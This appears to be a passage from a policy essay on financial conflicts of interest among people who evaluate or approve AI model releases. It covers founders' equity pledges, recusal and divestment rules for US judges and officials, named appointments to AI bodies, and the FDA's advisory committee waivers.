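The Public Benefit Fund rewards growth even more strongly. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share. If the board used this power in full, a 50% rise in the share price from $83 would increase the fund's stake from 5% to 7% of the company and more than double its value, from about $70 billion to about $148 billion. A director who believes in the fund's work therefore has a reason to want the share price to rise, even without owning shares.

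### Do billionaires still mind losing money?

The founders' personal stake can still matter even though someone with $4 billion is in no danger of poverty. Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their wealth, which means that each doubling adds the same amount. On this assumption, a fall from $4 billion to $2.8 billion reduces wellbeing as much as a fall from $20 billion to $14 billion, because both are falls of 30%. The pledge would then not reduce the effect of a bad risk finding on a founder's wellbeing, since it shrinks the founder's wealth and the loss in the same proportion.

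That assumption probably exaggerates how much billionaires suffer. A founder with $2.8 billion left could spend $50 million a year for 56 years without earning any interest. But people also want money for status and influence, and a founder may treat the share price as a measure of their life's work. A pledge does not affect this last motive. We can only guess how much any of these motives matter to Anthropic's founders.

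Founders who pledge equity may care more about the money they donate than the money they keep. An extra billion dollars does little for a billionaire's comfort, but it would buy many malaria nets, and charitable causes can nearly always use more. A pledge could therefore strengthen the wish for a high share price in a founder who had never planned to give. Anthropic's founders probably had that wish before they pledged. AsiaOne reports that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another founder, were discussing which charities could do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car.

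### When generosity favours release

Suppose a founder believes that a good health charity can save a life for $5,000. If a 30% fall cut the planned gifts by $4.8 billion, the founder would expect 960,000 fewer lives to be saved. Most people know to be suspicious of their own greed, but they are less likely to guard against their wish to save a million people. A founder who looks for flaws in a worrying test result because of that wish is still engaged in motivated reasoning.

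The same arithmetic ought to make the founder, whose motive is charitable, far more careful about the worst risks than a selfish shareholder would be. About eight billion people are alive, so on a simple count, losing 960,000 lives is equivalent to a roughly 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone. A founder who counted lives consistently would accept the 30% fall to prevent any larger chance of extinction. The purely selfish shareholder described earlier, who lost a tenth of her shares by rejecting a model, would approve it unless the chance of disaster was above 10%.

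Pledging equity is less safe when the possible harms are smaller. If a new model might help criminals cause a few hundred deaths, a founder could sincerely conclude that the gifts justify releasing it, although the people at risk never agreed to the exchange. Estimates of extinction risk are also much too rough to distinguish 1 in 8,000 from 1 in 80,000, so a founder who badly wants the gifts to go ahead could easily settle on the lower figure.

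### Colleagues' shares

The employee who pledged half their equity accepts that having money for charity that depends on Anthropic's success is a source of bias, but argues that their own shares add very little to it. Their colleagues have pledged far larger sums to similar causes, so the employee reasons that even without any equity, they would have had 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

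An employee who pledges $2 million and receives a 3-for-1 match directs $8 million to charity, about 0.01% of the $76 billion that TechCrunch estimated for all employees' pledges and matches. If the shares fell by 10%, charities would lose $7.6 billion whether or not this employee had pledged.

The argument applies only to people who like the causes their colleagues support, so an employee who wants to fund their home town's hospital gets little from everyone else's pledges. People may also care more about gifts they choose and get thanked for than about equal gifts from someone else. And the argument doesn't cover the shares an employee keeps.

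If the employee is right, though, every remedy that works by changing one person's holdings is limited, because an evaluator on a cash salary or a trustee with no equity can have the same hopes for the same charities. A trustee could even run a nonprofit that expects large gifts from Anthropic's staff. Companies can partly address this by asking evaluators and trustees to disclose any charity they work for or help govern that expects money from the company's shareholders, but they can't do much about an evaluator's general wish for good causes to prosper.

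The employee had considered irrevocably giving up all their equity, mainly because it might be useful in a crisis to have someone on staff whom outsiders could see was free of this bias. They doubted it would change their own judgment much. An irrevocable gift can indeed increase trust even if the giver's beliefs stay the same. A revocable pledge builds less trust, because a sceptic can suspect that the giver will take the money back.

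### Funders with AI shares

Some of the largest donors to AI safety work also invested early in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Moskovitz was once a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. On the day the shares began trading, the newspaper published a statement in which Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

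The transfer was a much stronger step than a pledge because it ended the couple's personal interest in those shares. They may still have a charitable interest, since the stake would be worth billions of dollars and, if the nonprofit still holds it, a fall in the share price would reduce what the nonprofit can give. The secrecy is a weakness because outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit has sold the shares or which organisations depend on it.

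Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, has gone further in public. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under control, and he called for a halt to training, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. Amodei approached him for money in early 2021, and his investment in Anthropic has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). He had also spent years funding AI safety work.

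Tallinn's statement is good evidence that a large stake doesn't dictate what its owner says, but weaker evidence that a stake has no influence on people who decide about releases. The statement probably cost him very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he held $1 billion of shares, that a halt would halve their value, and that his interview made a halt more likely by 1 in 10,000. His expected loss would be $50,000, a quarter of the weighted exposure calculated earlier for a staff evaluator with $4 million in shares. A halt might not hurt Anthropic's investors much, because Tallinn would let companies keep using their current models, which could protect the leading companies from new competitors. The BBC noted that some critics dismiss the industry's calls for regulation for this reason.

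The organisations that receive the money have a conflict of interest too. A hypothetical nonprofit that tests AI models might have a budget of $10 million a year and get 60% of it from donors whose wealth is mostly in AI shares. If those shares fell by 30% and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the nonprofit would lose $1.8 million, enough to pay nine researchers $200,000 each. The researchers' jobs could therefore depend on AI share prices even if they owned no shares themselves. Their donors' opinions could also influence them in the opposite direction, since people like Tallinn and Moskovitz fund this work because they are worried. Staff could feel pressure to sound alarmed in public while hoping that their donors' shares keep rising.

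METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, which avoids the most direct version of this problem. Its policy doesn't cover an outside investor with a large stake in AI companies, or a grantmaker that expects new money from AI wealth. Such expectations already affect budgets. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, a step that AsiaOne connects with the coming wave of donations. Evaluation groups should disclose any donor who supplies a substantial part of their income, and roughly how much of that donor's wealth is in AI companies.

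### Four ways to design a pledge

A founder who wants to reduce the conflict as well as give money away has several options. The table applies each one to a founder who has $20 billion in shares and gives away 80% of them, and shows what a 30% fall in the share price would cost.

| Design | Who controls the pledged shares | Founder's own loss | Loss to planned gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable pledge | The founder | $1.2 billion, or up to $6 billion if the founder backs out | Up to $4.8 billion |
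| Binding pledge | The founder, until the agreed date | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Shares moved to a donor-advised fund | The charity that runs the fund, with the founder's advice | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Shares sold and proceeds diversified | Nobody at the company | $1.2 billion | Little or nothing |

A founder who makes a revocable pledge can still decide to keep the money. If there is a 10% chance that they will back out, their expected personal stake is the unpledged $4 billion plus a tenth of the pledged $16 billion, or $5.6 billion. A binding pledge removes this uncertainty, which makes it better for the charities and for public trust, but the value of the gifts still depends on the share price.

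With a donor-advised fund, the donor permanently transfers ownership of the shares to a public charity, then recommends grants from the account that holds them. But such funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes notes, so the shares could stay in the account for years, and the donor would keep wanting them to rise in value. A donor-advised fund reduces the conflict further only if the charity sells the shares.

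Of the four designs, only selling the pledged shares and spreading the proceeds over other investments ends the gifts' dependence on Anthropic's share price. As with an evaluator's index fund, the new investments should exclude AI companies and chipmakers. In the United States, donating the shares first and letting the charity sell them is usually cheaper, because a founder who sold first would owe tax on the gain.

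This design has disadvantages for a donor. If Anthropic's shares tripled after the sale, the charities would have missed out on $32 billion from each founder's gift, so a founder who wants to counter the concentration of wealth may reasonably prefer to keep the shares. The sale would also take time. Eighty percent of the founders' shares is about 1.35 billion, more than the 980 million sold in the record IPO, so selling them all at once would push the price down.

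The founders could still make a binding commitment now to donate shares in fixed instalments once the lockup ends, with the recipients selling the shares as soon as they receive them. A fixed schedule would also stop the founders from timing their gifts to follow good news. After the last instalment, each founder would still have $4 billion in Anthropic shares. A 10% fall would cost each of them $400 million, a thousand times what the staff evaluator with $4 million in shares would lose.

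## Divestment and recusal

Divestment would require a founder to give up the shares kept after a pledge, and recusal would keep the founder out of the decision. American judges and officials have worked under both kinds of rules for decades, and have broken them often enough to show where the rules are weak.

### The rule for judges

Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code sets an unusually strict rule for federal judges. A judge must step aside on learning that they, their spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in one of the parties. Ownership counts "however small", so one share is enough. Judges must also keep track of their own finances and make a reasonable effort to know their family's.

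The recusal rule for judges is clear, but it oddly treats shares more strictly than debt. Judge Carl Barbier, who handled the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, owned debentures (loans that pay interest) in companies involved in the case, and an appeals court let him stay. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* explains that he would have had to step aside if he had owned a single share in Halliburton or Transocean. Yet someone who has lent $100,000 to a shaky company can lose far more from a large verdict than someone who owns one share. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to argue about how large a holding is too large, so a conflicted judge has little room to reach a convenient answer.

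Two exceptions apply. Investing in a mutual fund does not count as owning the shares it holds, unless the judge helps manage the fund. And a judge who discovers a financial interest in a party after spending substantial time on a case can sell the interest and continue, provided the outcome could not have substantially affected that interest.

Congress added the second exception in 1988, after a dispute over a class action against makers of industrial gases. According to the appeal opinion on Justia, Judge Getzendanner first disclosed her husband's IBM and Kodak shares in May 1984. More than a year later Union Carbide, a defendant, asked her to step aside because both companies had bought gases from the defendants. Her husband sold the shares, and the appeals court let her continue. Without the option to sell, a party could save its objection until a case was going badly. But a late sale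 can't undo rulings the judge has already made. Similarly, an AI evaluator who sells her shares halfway through an assessment chose which tests to run while she still owned them.

The parties cannot waive an objection to a judge's financial interest, even if both trust the judge. They can waive only the more general objection that someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, and only after full disclosure on the record.

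A judge can also be indebted to a party without having a financial stake in it. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton, a smaller mine operator, and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused to recuse himself and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict.

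In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the Constitution had required Justice Brent Benjamin of West Virginia's Supreme Court to withdraw from the case. The majority asked whether, on a realistic view of human psychology, someone in Benjamin's position posed too great a risk of bias. Because this test was objective, the majority did not try to establish whether he was actually biased. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the test was too vague and listed 40 questions that lower courts would have to answer, starting with how much money is too much. When the state court heard the case again without Benjamin, Massey won again, by four votes to one.

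The objective test suits AI evaluators well because people rarely notice their own motivated reasoning. A company can decide that a person with $4 million in its shares shouldn't judge its models, and it doesn't have to accuse her of anything. Roberts's objection is also fair, and the best answer is to use a fixed limit for shares, which are easy to count, and the broader test for debts and loyalties.

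### How judges policed themselves

Judges mostly decide for themselves whether to step aside. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases in about a decade involving companies in which they or their families owned stock (ABA Journal, *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*). About two thirds of district judges disclosed individual stocks, and nearly one in five of those, or about 13% of all district judges, had heard at least one such case (extract in Slashdot, *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law by Hearing Cases*). Sixty-one judges traded shares in a party while the case was under way, according to *Justice Roberts gets it wrong*, by the ethics watchdog CREW.

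The federal courts handled millions of cases in that period, so the violations were a tiny share of the total. But the rule is about as clear as a conflict rule can be, and the people breaking it were judges. They had also had warnings. The Center for Public Integrity had earlier checked three years of disclosures from 255 of the 258 federal appeals judges and found 26 conflicts, 24 of them involving stock. The courts had screened for conflicts with software since a Washington Post investigation in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*, but such software can only match the names that someone enters. Many judges told the Journal that they hadn't known of any conflict, and 56 of them notified the parties after its reporters contacted them.

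The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest* reports the Journal's finding that about two thirds of the judges in these cases ruled in their own or their family's financial interest. This is weak evidence that owning shares affected the rulings, because the Journal was checking compliance and had no comparison group. If big companies also win two thirds of the time before judges who own none of their shares, the shares made no difference, but if they win only half the time, the shares may have mattered a great deal. Federal courts assign most cases at random, so researchers could compare the rulings of judges who own shares with those of judges who don't in similar cases.

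Congress responded in 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act. Judges must now report stock trades above $1,000 within 45 days, and the courts must publish financial disclosures in a searchable online database. A litigant can therefore find a conflict during the case instead of reading about it in a newspaper years later, although the judge still makes the first check.

Patrice (2021), in *Federal Judges Make Tidy Profit Ruling In Favor Of Companies They Own*, complains that judges may own stock but may not put it in a blind trust, where a trustee trades without telling the owner. A blind trust would help less than it seems to, because the owner knows what is in it on the first day. The conflict fades only as the trustee sells the original shares, so it is simpler for the owner to sell them outright.

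The judges' main mistake was to rely on the conflicted person's memory. AI companies can avoid this by having a compliance officer compare the company's equity records with the list of people assigned to each evaluation before the work starts.

### The rule for US officials

Section 208 of title 18, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to participate "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as participating. The ban applies where the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016).

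The law covers the financial interests of the official and of the official's spouse, minor children, business partners and any organisation where the official is a director or employee. It also covers the interests of any organisation with which the official is negotiating a job, so a government tester who is discussing a post with an AI company has to stop testing its models. The president is exempt. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Donald Trump has not used a blind trust and has continued to trade stocks in office while his family's businesses have become more involved in AI.

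An official with a conflict can recuse themselves, sell the holding or get a waiver. Small holdings are exempt for officials, though a judge would have to withdraw over a single share. The regulations have long allowed officials to hold up to $15,000 in the publicly traded shares of a company that is a party to the matter, and up to $25,000 if the matter is general, such as a rule for a whole industry.

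Waiver rules differ even more. Nobody can excuse a judge with a financial interest in a party, but whoever appoints an official can excuse them by finding in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to affect their service. The appointer usually wants the official in the job, and so also has a conflict of interest. The public can request a copy of a waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) describes a waiver that let an investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission keep stock in companies under investigation. The government had redacted the investigator's name.

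Officials who sell can postpone the tax on their gain if the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture and they put the proceeds into US government bonds or a diversified fund within 60 days. They then owe no tax on the gain until they sell the new investment. If the evaluator with $4 million in company shares had paid almost nothing for them, she would normally owe about $950,000 in federal tax when she sold, but a certificate would let her keep that money invested.

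Temporary experts, known as special government employees, can't get a certificate of divestiture, and neither can people who sell shares to take a safety job at a company or nonprofit. These are the people AI evaluation most needs. Extending the certificate's tax deferral to them would cost the Treasury little, since it only delays the tax, and would remove one of the stronger reasons given for waivers.

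### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was a special government employee, a status that allows people to keep a private job but limits their government work to 130 days in any 365. He remained a general partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

Sacks and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. Axios reported that, according to a White House memo posted in June 2025, he was also selling his stakes in leading AI companies and large cloud providers, including xAI and Meta. The White House gave him waivers for the rest. The crypto waiver, quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*, covered matters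 "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This let him work on rules for the whole industry, where an adviser with many small stakes can help all of them at once.

Sacks and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. The New York Times's *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that his ethics filings did not disclose the value of the remaining stakes. Without those amounts, outsiders cannot test the claim that the interest was insubstantial. 400 stakes would be worth $4 million if they averaged $10,000 each, or $400 million if they averaged $1 million.

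Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told NPR that the waivers lacked any rigorous analysis and were "like a presidential pardon in advance." Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at great cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict. His sales were a real sacrifice and removed some of the most obvious conflicts, but their size doesn't measure how much he could still make. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. Many of the firms he and Craft still owned might welcome that order.

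Sacks's investments may not explain his advice, since he was widely known to support fast AI development. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment. A full sale of the investments would have addressed Clark's criticism but not Bannon's.

The time limit was a weak safeguard too. In a letter published in September 2025, eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft said that he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, but no public record showed how many days he had worked.

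Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, Reuters reported. He said his time as a special government employee had ended. Section 208 makes waivers easier for special government employees on advisory committees of this type, because the appointing official only has to certify that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Drug regulators have long relied on similar waivers for outside experts. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as Trump's top adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". An adviser can therefore move to a post with a looser conflict rule and keep much of the same influence.

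### A director who lasted four days

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department told Mitchell (2026) only that it had decided to go in a different direction, as reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

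"Ties" could mean shares, friendships or a former employer the administration disliked. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns could have sold any shares, but that would not have resolved a political objection to Anthropic. A published rule stating what directors must sell and which decisions they must recuse themselves from would make it harder for an administration to use a conflict of interest as a pretext, and for a director with a real conflict to dismiss criticism as political.

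His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing the centre in law would partly protect it from political influence. That would help, because a conflict rule is of little use to an agency that can lose its director at any time for other reasons.

### Two British appointments

Ian Hogarth was a technology investor with stakes in many AI companies, including Anthropic, when the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce in June 2023. He had also warned publicly about a race to build "God-like AI". As a condition of the job, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that the taskforce would examine.

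These terms suited the job because they covered the companies whose value his findings could affect most directly. They could also be very expensive. Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023, and its IPO price put its value at about $1.4 trillion. Even if new share issues had halved an early investor's percentage stake, shares sold for $100,000 in 2023 would have been worth roughly $17 million at the IPO. Few public servants will knowingly give up that much, so governments should ask them to divest before the shares become so valuable, or offer something in return.

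Suzanne Ashman's case was less open. In May 2026 she became managing partner of Sovereign AI, a British government fund with £640 million to invest in AI startups. She stands to profit from three companies the fund has backed, according to *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit* (Williamson, 2026). She has personally invested in one of them directly. She would profit from the other two, CuspAI and Olix, through carried interest, a share of the profits that venture capital funds pay to their managers. She holds carried interest in 17 fund vehicles set up by her former employers.

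The public learned of this by accident. When Williamson's outlet, The Nerve, requested information about her AI investments, the department replied that answering would cost too much, but mistakenly attached her private disclosure to the email. Her interests don't show that she influenced any of the investments, and her job is to choose promising companies, not to judge how dangerous they are. But colleagues and outsiders can't check a recusal if they don't know what it should cover.

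Carried interest is usually hard to sell, because fund agreements tend to restrict transfers and nobody knows its value until the fund sells its companies. Recusal is more practical here than it was for Sacks, because an investment fund considers one company at a time and most of the conflicts involve specific companies. Ashman would also need to avoid decisions about close competitors of CuspAI and Olix, since public money for a rival could reduce her profits.

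### Paul Christiano's two posts

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC, which can halt a release, he remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The foundation stated in a footnote to its announcement that he would recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI "as well as all model evaluations."

The second part of this recusal is necessary because OpenAI could win customers from a rival if CAISI found the rival's model dangerous, and avoiding only OpenAI's models would leave Christiano judging its rivals. Section 208 also treats the financial interests of an organisation as those of an official who serves as its director, so the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion in OpenAI counts as Christiano's own interest. He would have this conflict even if he owned no shares, and he can't remove it by divesting because the stake isn't his to sell.

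Christiano's recusal from model evaluations is a serious loss for CAISI. According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations when Fall was director, some of them on unreleased models. Christiano helped with this work, including assessments of capabilities that matter to national security. He can still advise on research and standards, but it is unclear how much of that work the recusal also covers. A guide to testing models for dangerous abilities, for example, isn't a model evaluation, but it affects only OpenAI and a handful of other companies. CAISI has also changed leaders three times in about a year, which makes the experience of its senior advisers more valuable.

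OpenAI's safety committee gains an expert who knows how the government tests models, and OpenAI gives up little in return, because the recusal in the footnote restricts his work at CAISI but not his work for OpenAI. He may know confidential facts about competitors' unreleased models, and outsiders cannot check whether he keeps those facts out of the committee's discussions. The Foundation could reduce this problem by also having him step aside whenever the committee discusses how OpenAI should deal with CAISI.

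The public may still benefit overall, because a committee member who can vote to halt a release has more direct power over a dangerous model than an adviser to an agency that tests models by agreement with their developers. That supports taking the OpenAI post, but it doesn't justify keeping both. Once Christiano had withdrawn from all model evaluations, the government would have lost much less than before if he had left CAISI entirely, and nobody would have to decide which CAISI documents were safe for him to read.

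### When recusal breaks down

A judge who withdraws over one shareholding hands the case to another judge, who doesn't work for the first. Recusal is much harder to apply to Sam Altman's outside investments. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had stakes in more than 400 companies and holdings worth at least $2.8 billion. He held no equity directly in OpenAI, so his financial exposure was mostly through the companies around it.

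The number of holdings is itself a problem. If each of 400 companies had only a 2% chance of seeking a deal with OpenAI in a given year, Altman would have to recuse himself about eight times a year. OpenAI would have to negotiate those deals without its chief executive, and somebody would have to notice each conflict in time, which judges with far fewer holdings have failed to do.

When someone is recused, the people who decide instead may know what that person wants. In May 2024, Reddit agreed to let OpenAI use its content. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a large shareholder in Reddit. OpenAI disclosed his stake and said that its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. The directors' approval was a useful safeguard, but Lightcap's role was a weaker one because he worked for Altman and knew that Altman owned Reddit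 shares. He may have negotiated as hard as anyone could, but outsiders can't tell. Decisions should go to people whose pay and promotion the recused person doesn't control.

Recusal is weakest where a decision affects the whole sector. Altman has invested heavily in Helion, which is developing fusion power, and until 2025 he chaired Oklo, which develops nuclear reactors. Both stand to gain if AI data centres need much more electricity. A decision to slow the training of new models could lower the value of his energy investments, although nobody at OpenAI would think of it as a decision about Helion. If Altman withdrew from every decision that affects the demand for computing power, he couldn't do his job. Sacks had the same difficulty with rules for the AI industry.

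Even a successful recusal can deprive the remaining decision-makers of information. If Altman knows of a defect in a reactor design that OpenAI plans to rely on, his colleagues need to hear about it. Before he withdraws, they can ask him for a written statement of the facts, without any recommendation, and keep it with the decision.

### Choosing a remedy

Someone deciding among these remedies can take the questions in order:

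1. Can the person sell the holding? If its value depends on decisions central to the post, they should sell it before they see any evidence.
2. If they can't sell it, how many decisions does it touch? Recusal is suitable if there are few, if people can identify them in advance, and if someone competent who doesn't report to the person can take over.
3. If the conflict affects much of the job, the organisation should choose a different person, or ask this one to give up the other role.
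4. If nobody else has the necessary knowledge, a waiver can let the person give advice but not decide. It should state the value of the holding and have an end date, and the signature should come from someone who did not choose the appointee.

A tenth of the main decisions seems a reasonable upper limit for recusal. No study supports that exact figure, but a person who misses many more than that isn't doing the job the organisation needs.

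| Person | Can they sell? | What the conflict affects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with $4 million in her employer's shares | Yes, once they vest | Nearly every evaluation | Divest; exchange unvested shares for cash |
| Judge whose spouse owns shares in one party | Yes | One case | Recuse, or divest if the discovery comes late |
| Hogarth | Yes, for personal holdings | Nearly all the taskforce's work | Divest |
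| Sacks | Only slowly, with more than 400 investments | Most AI policy | Choose someone else, or limit him to advice |
| Ashman | Probably not the carried interest | Certain startups and their rivals | Recuse, if these are a small part of the fund's work |
| Christiano | No | All of CAISI's model evaluations | Give up one post |
| Altman | Partly | Deals with his companies, and plans for power and computing | Sell energy and chip holdings; recuse from the remaining deals |

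This rule is stricter than the treatment Sacks, Christiano and Altman received. It would exclude some capable people, and the field has few of them. In such cases, the best compromise is to let them advise, because the organisation can discount an expert's view and leave the decision to someone else. Section 208 doesn't allow even this without a waiver, since it counts advice as participation. A waiver limited to advice, with the amounts published, is much easier to defend than a broad one that omits them.

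### Index funds full of AI companies

Selling company shares and buying an index fund is the standard way to divest, and the law encourages it. The recusal exception for judges covers any mutual fund that the judge doesn't help to manage, even one that holds only chipmakers' shares. *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* has separate exemptions for officials' mutual funds and securities. Holdings in diversified funds are exempt whatever their size, while the long-standing limit for holdings in funds that concentrate on an affected sector is $50,000.

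This distinction made more sense when broad funds were spread more evenly across the economy. By late 2025, a few giant technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An official could sell Nvidia shares, defer the tax and put the proceeds into a diversified fund whose largest holding was Nvidia.

Suppose an official has $2 million in such a fund. As in the earlier examples, an adverse finding about one company's model might lower the fund's value by 0.5%, or $10,000, which is unlikely to sway someone with that much money. But if the official recommended a halt to all large training runs, and AI-related shares fell by 30%, the fund would lose a tenth of its value, or $200,000, which is half the staff evaluator's exposure in those examples.

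A broad index fund is acceptable for someone who tests individual models, but not for someone who decides whether the whole industry should slow down. For the second group, an ethics office could count the AI portion of a fund as if it were a sector fund. If AI companies make up a third of the fund, the $50,000 limit would apply to anyone with more than $150,000 invested. Many people have that much in a retirement account, so it would be unreasonable to apply the rule to all staff. The few people it does cover would need somewhere else to put their savings, so their employer could add a fund without AI companies or chipmakers to its retirement plan.

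## Setting up independent advisory panels

When a conflict affects too much of someone's job for recusal to work, an organisation can put the question to a panel of outside experts instead. The best-studied panels of this kind are the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale. Committee members vote in public on specific drugs, so researchers have compared thousands of votes with members' financial ties. There is no comparable record yet for panels on AI.

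### How FDA screens its advisers

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a subject such as cancer drugs or medical devices. Members discuss a question, such as whether to approve a new painkiller, and usually vote on it, but the FDA makes the final decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the agency followed its advisers' recommendations in most cases. When they disagreed, the agency favoured approval more often than its advisers did.

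Before a meeting, each member fills in a form listing investments, jobs, contracts and grants connected with the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, explains that staff who find a conflict must either keep the member out or get a waiver. Most members are special government employees, so section 208 and its easier waiver test for advisory committees apply to them. FDA can also issue an "appearance authorization" to a member whose tie isn't legally a financial conflict but might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality.

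In January 2025, for example, the FDA gave a waiver to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two companies that competed with the one seeking approval. The agency judged the member's expertise necessary and noted that the stock made up less than 5% of their investments outside real estate.

Waivers are fairly rare. From June 2018 to September 2024, 17 drug committees invited members to meetings 2,566 times, which led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers. The cancer drugs committee accounted for nearly half of each, probably because cancer specialists are among the doctors most likely to receive industry money.

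The screening depends on honest and complete forms. FDA officials told GAO that they don't check the forms against other records, because they consider those records unreliable or not directly relevant. In 2019 the agency withdrew its published ten-step method for deciding who had a conflict and who deserved a waiver. It hasn't replaced the method, although Congress ordered new guidance in 2012.

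### The cap on waivers

Congress has also tried to limit waivers directly. A 2007 law, reproduced in US Code's *Conflicts of interest* (2011), required FDA to calculate the share of committee places that went to members with waivers in fiscal year 2007. In 2008 the share could be no more than 95% of that figure, and the limit fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012. If the 2007 share had been 10%, for example, the limit would have fallen from 9.5% in 2008 to 7.5% in 2012.

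Waivers became rarer after 2008, and two studies that GAO reviewed linked the fall to the law. But FDA had trouble filling its committees. Vacancy rates reached 24% in fiscal 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, though the cap may not have been the only reason. Congress abolished the cap from October 2012. The US Code still requires FDA to publish most waivers at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it.

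Waivers stayed rare even without the cap, going to between zero and almost 4% of participants each year from fiscal 2015 to 2024. FDA may have become better at finding experts without conflicts, but it can also admit people with ties through appearance authorizations. It granted 123 of these between fiscal 2018 and 2024, and says government ethics rules generally forbid it to publish them. A panel that publishes only its formal waivers can therefore look more independent than it is.

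### Do financial ties change votes?

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but recusals were very rare. They recounted 76 votes on specific drugs without the advisers who had conflicts. Excluding these advisers made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but never changed which side had the majority.

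Advisers with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for it, even though approval could hurt the company they had ties to. Too few advisers had ties to the drug's own maker for a reliable estimate. Advisers with any industry tie may tend to be more sympathetic to industry in general. If so, making them sell their shares might not have changed their votes.

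A 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, held just after the study period, went differently. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

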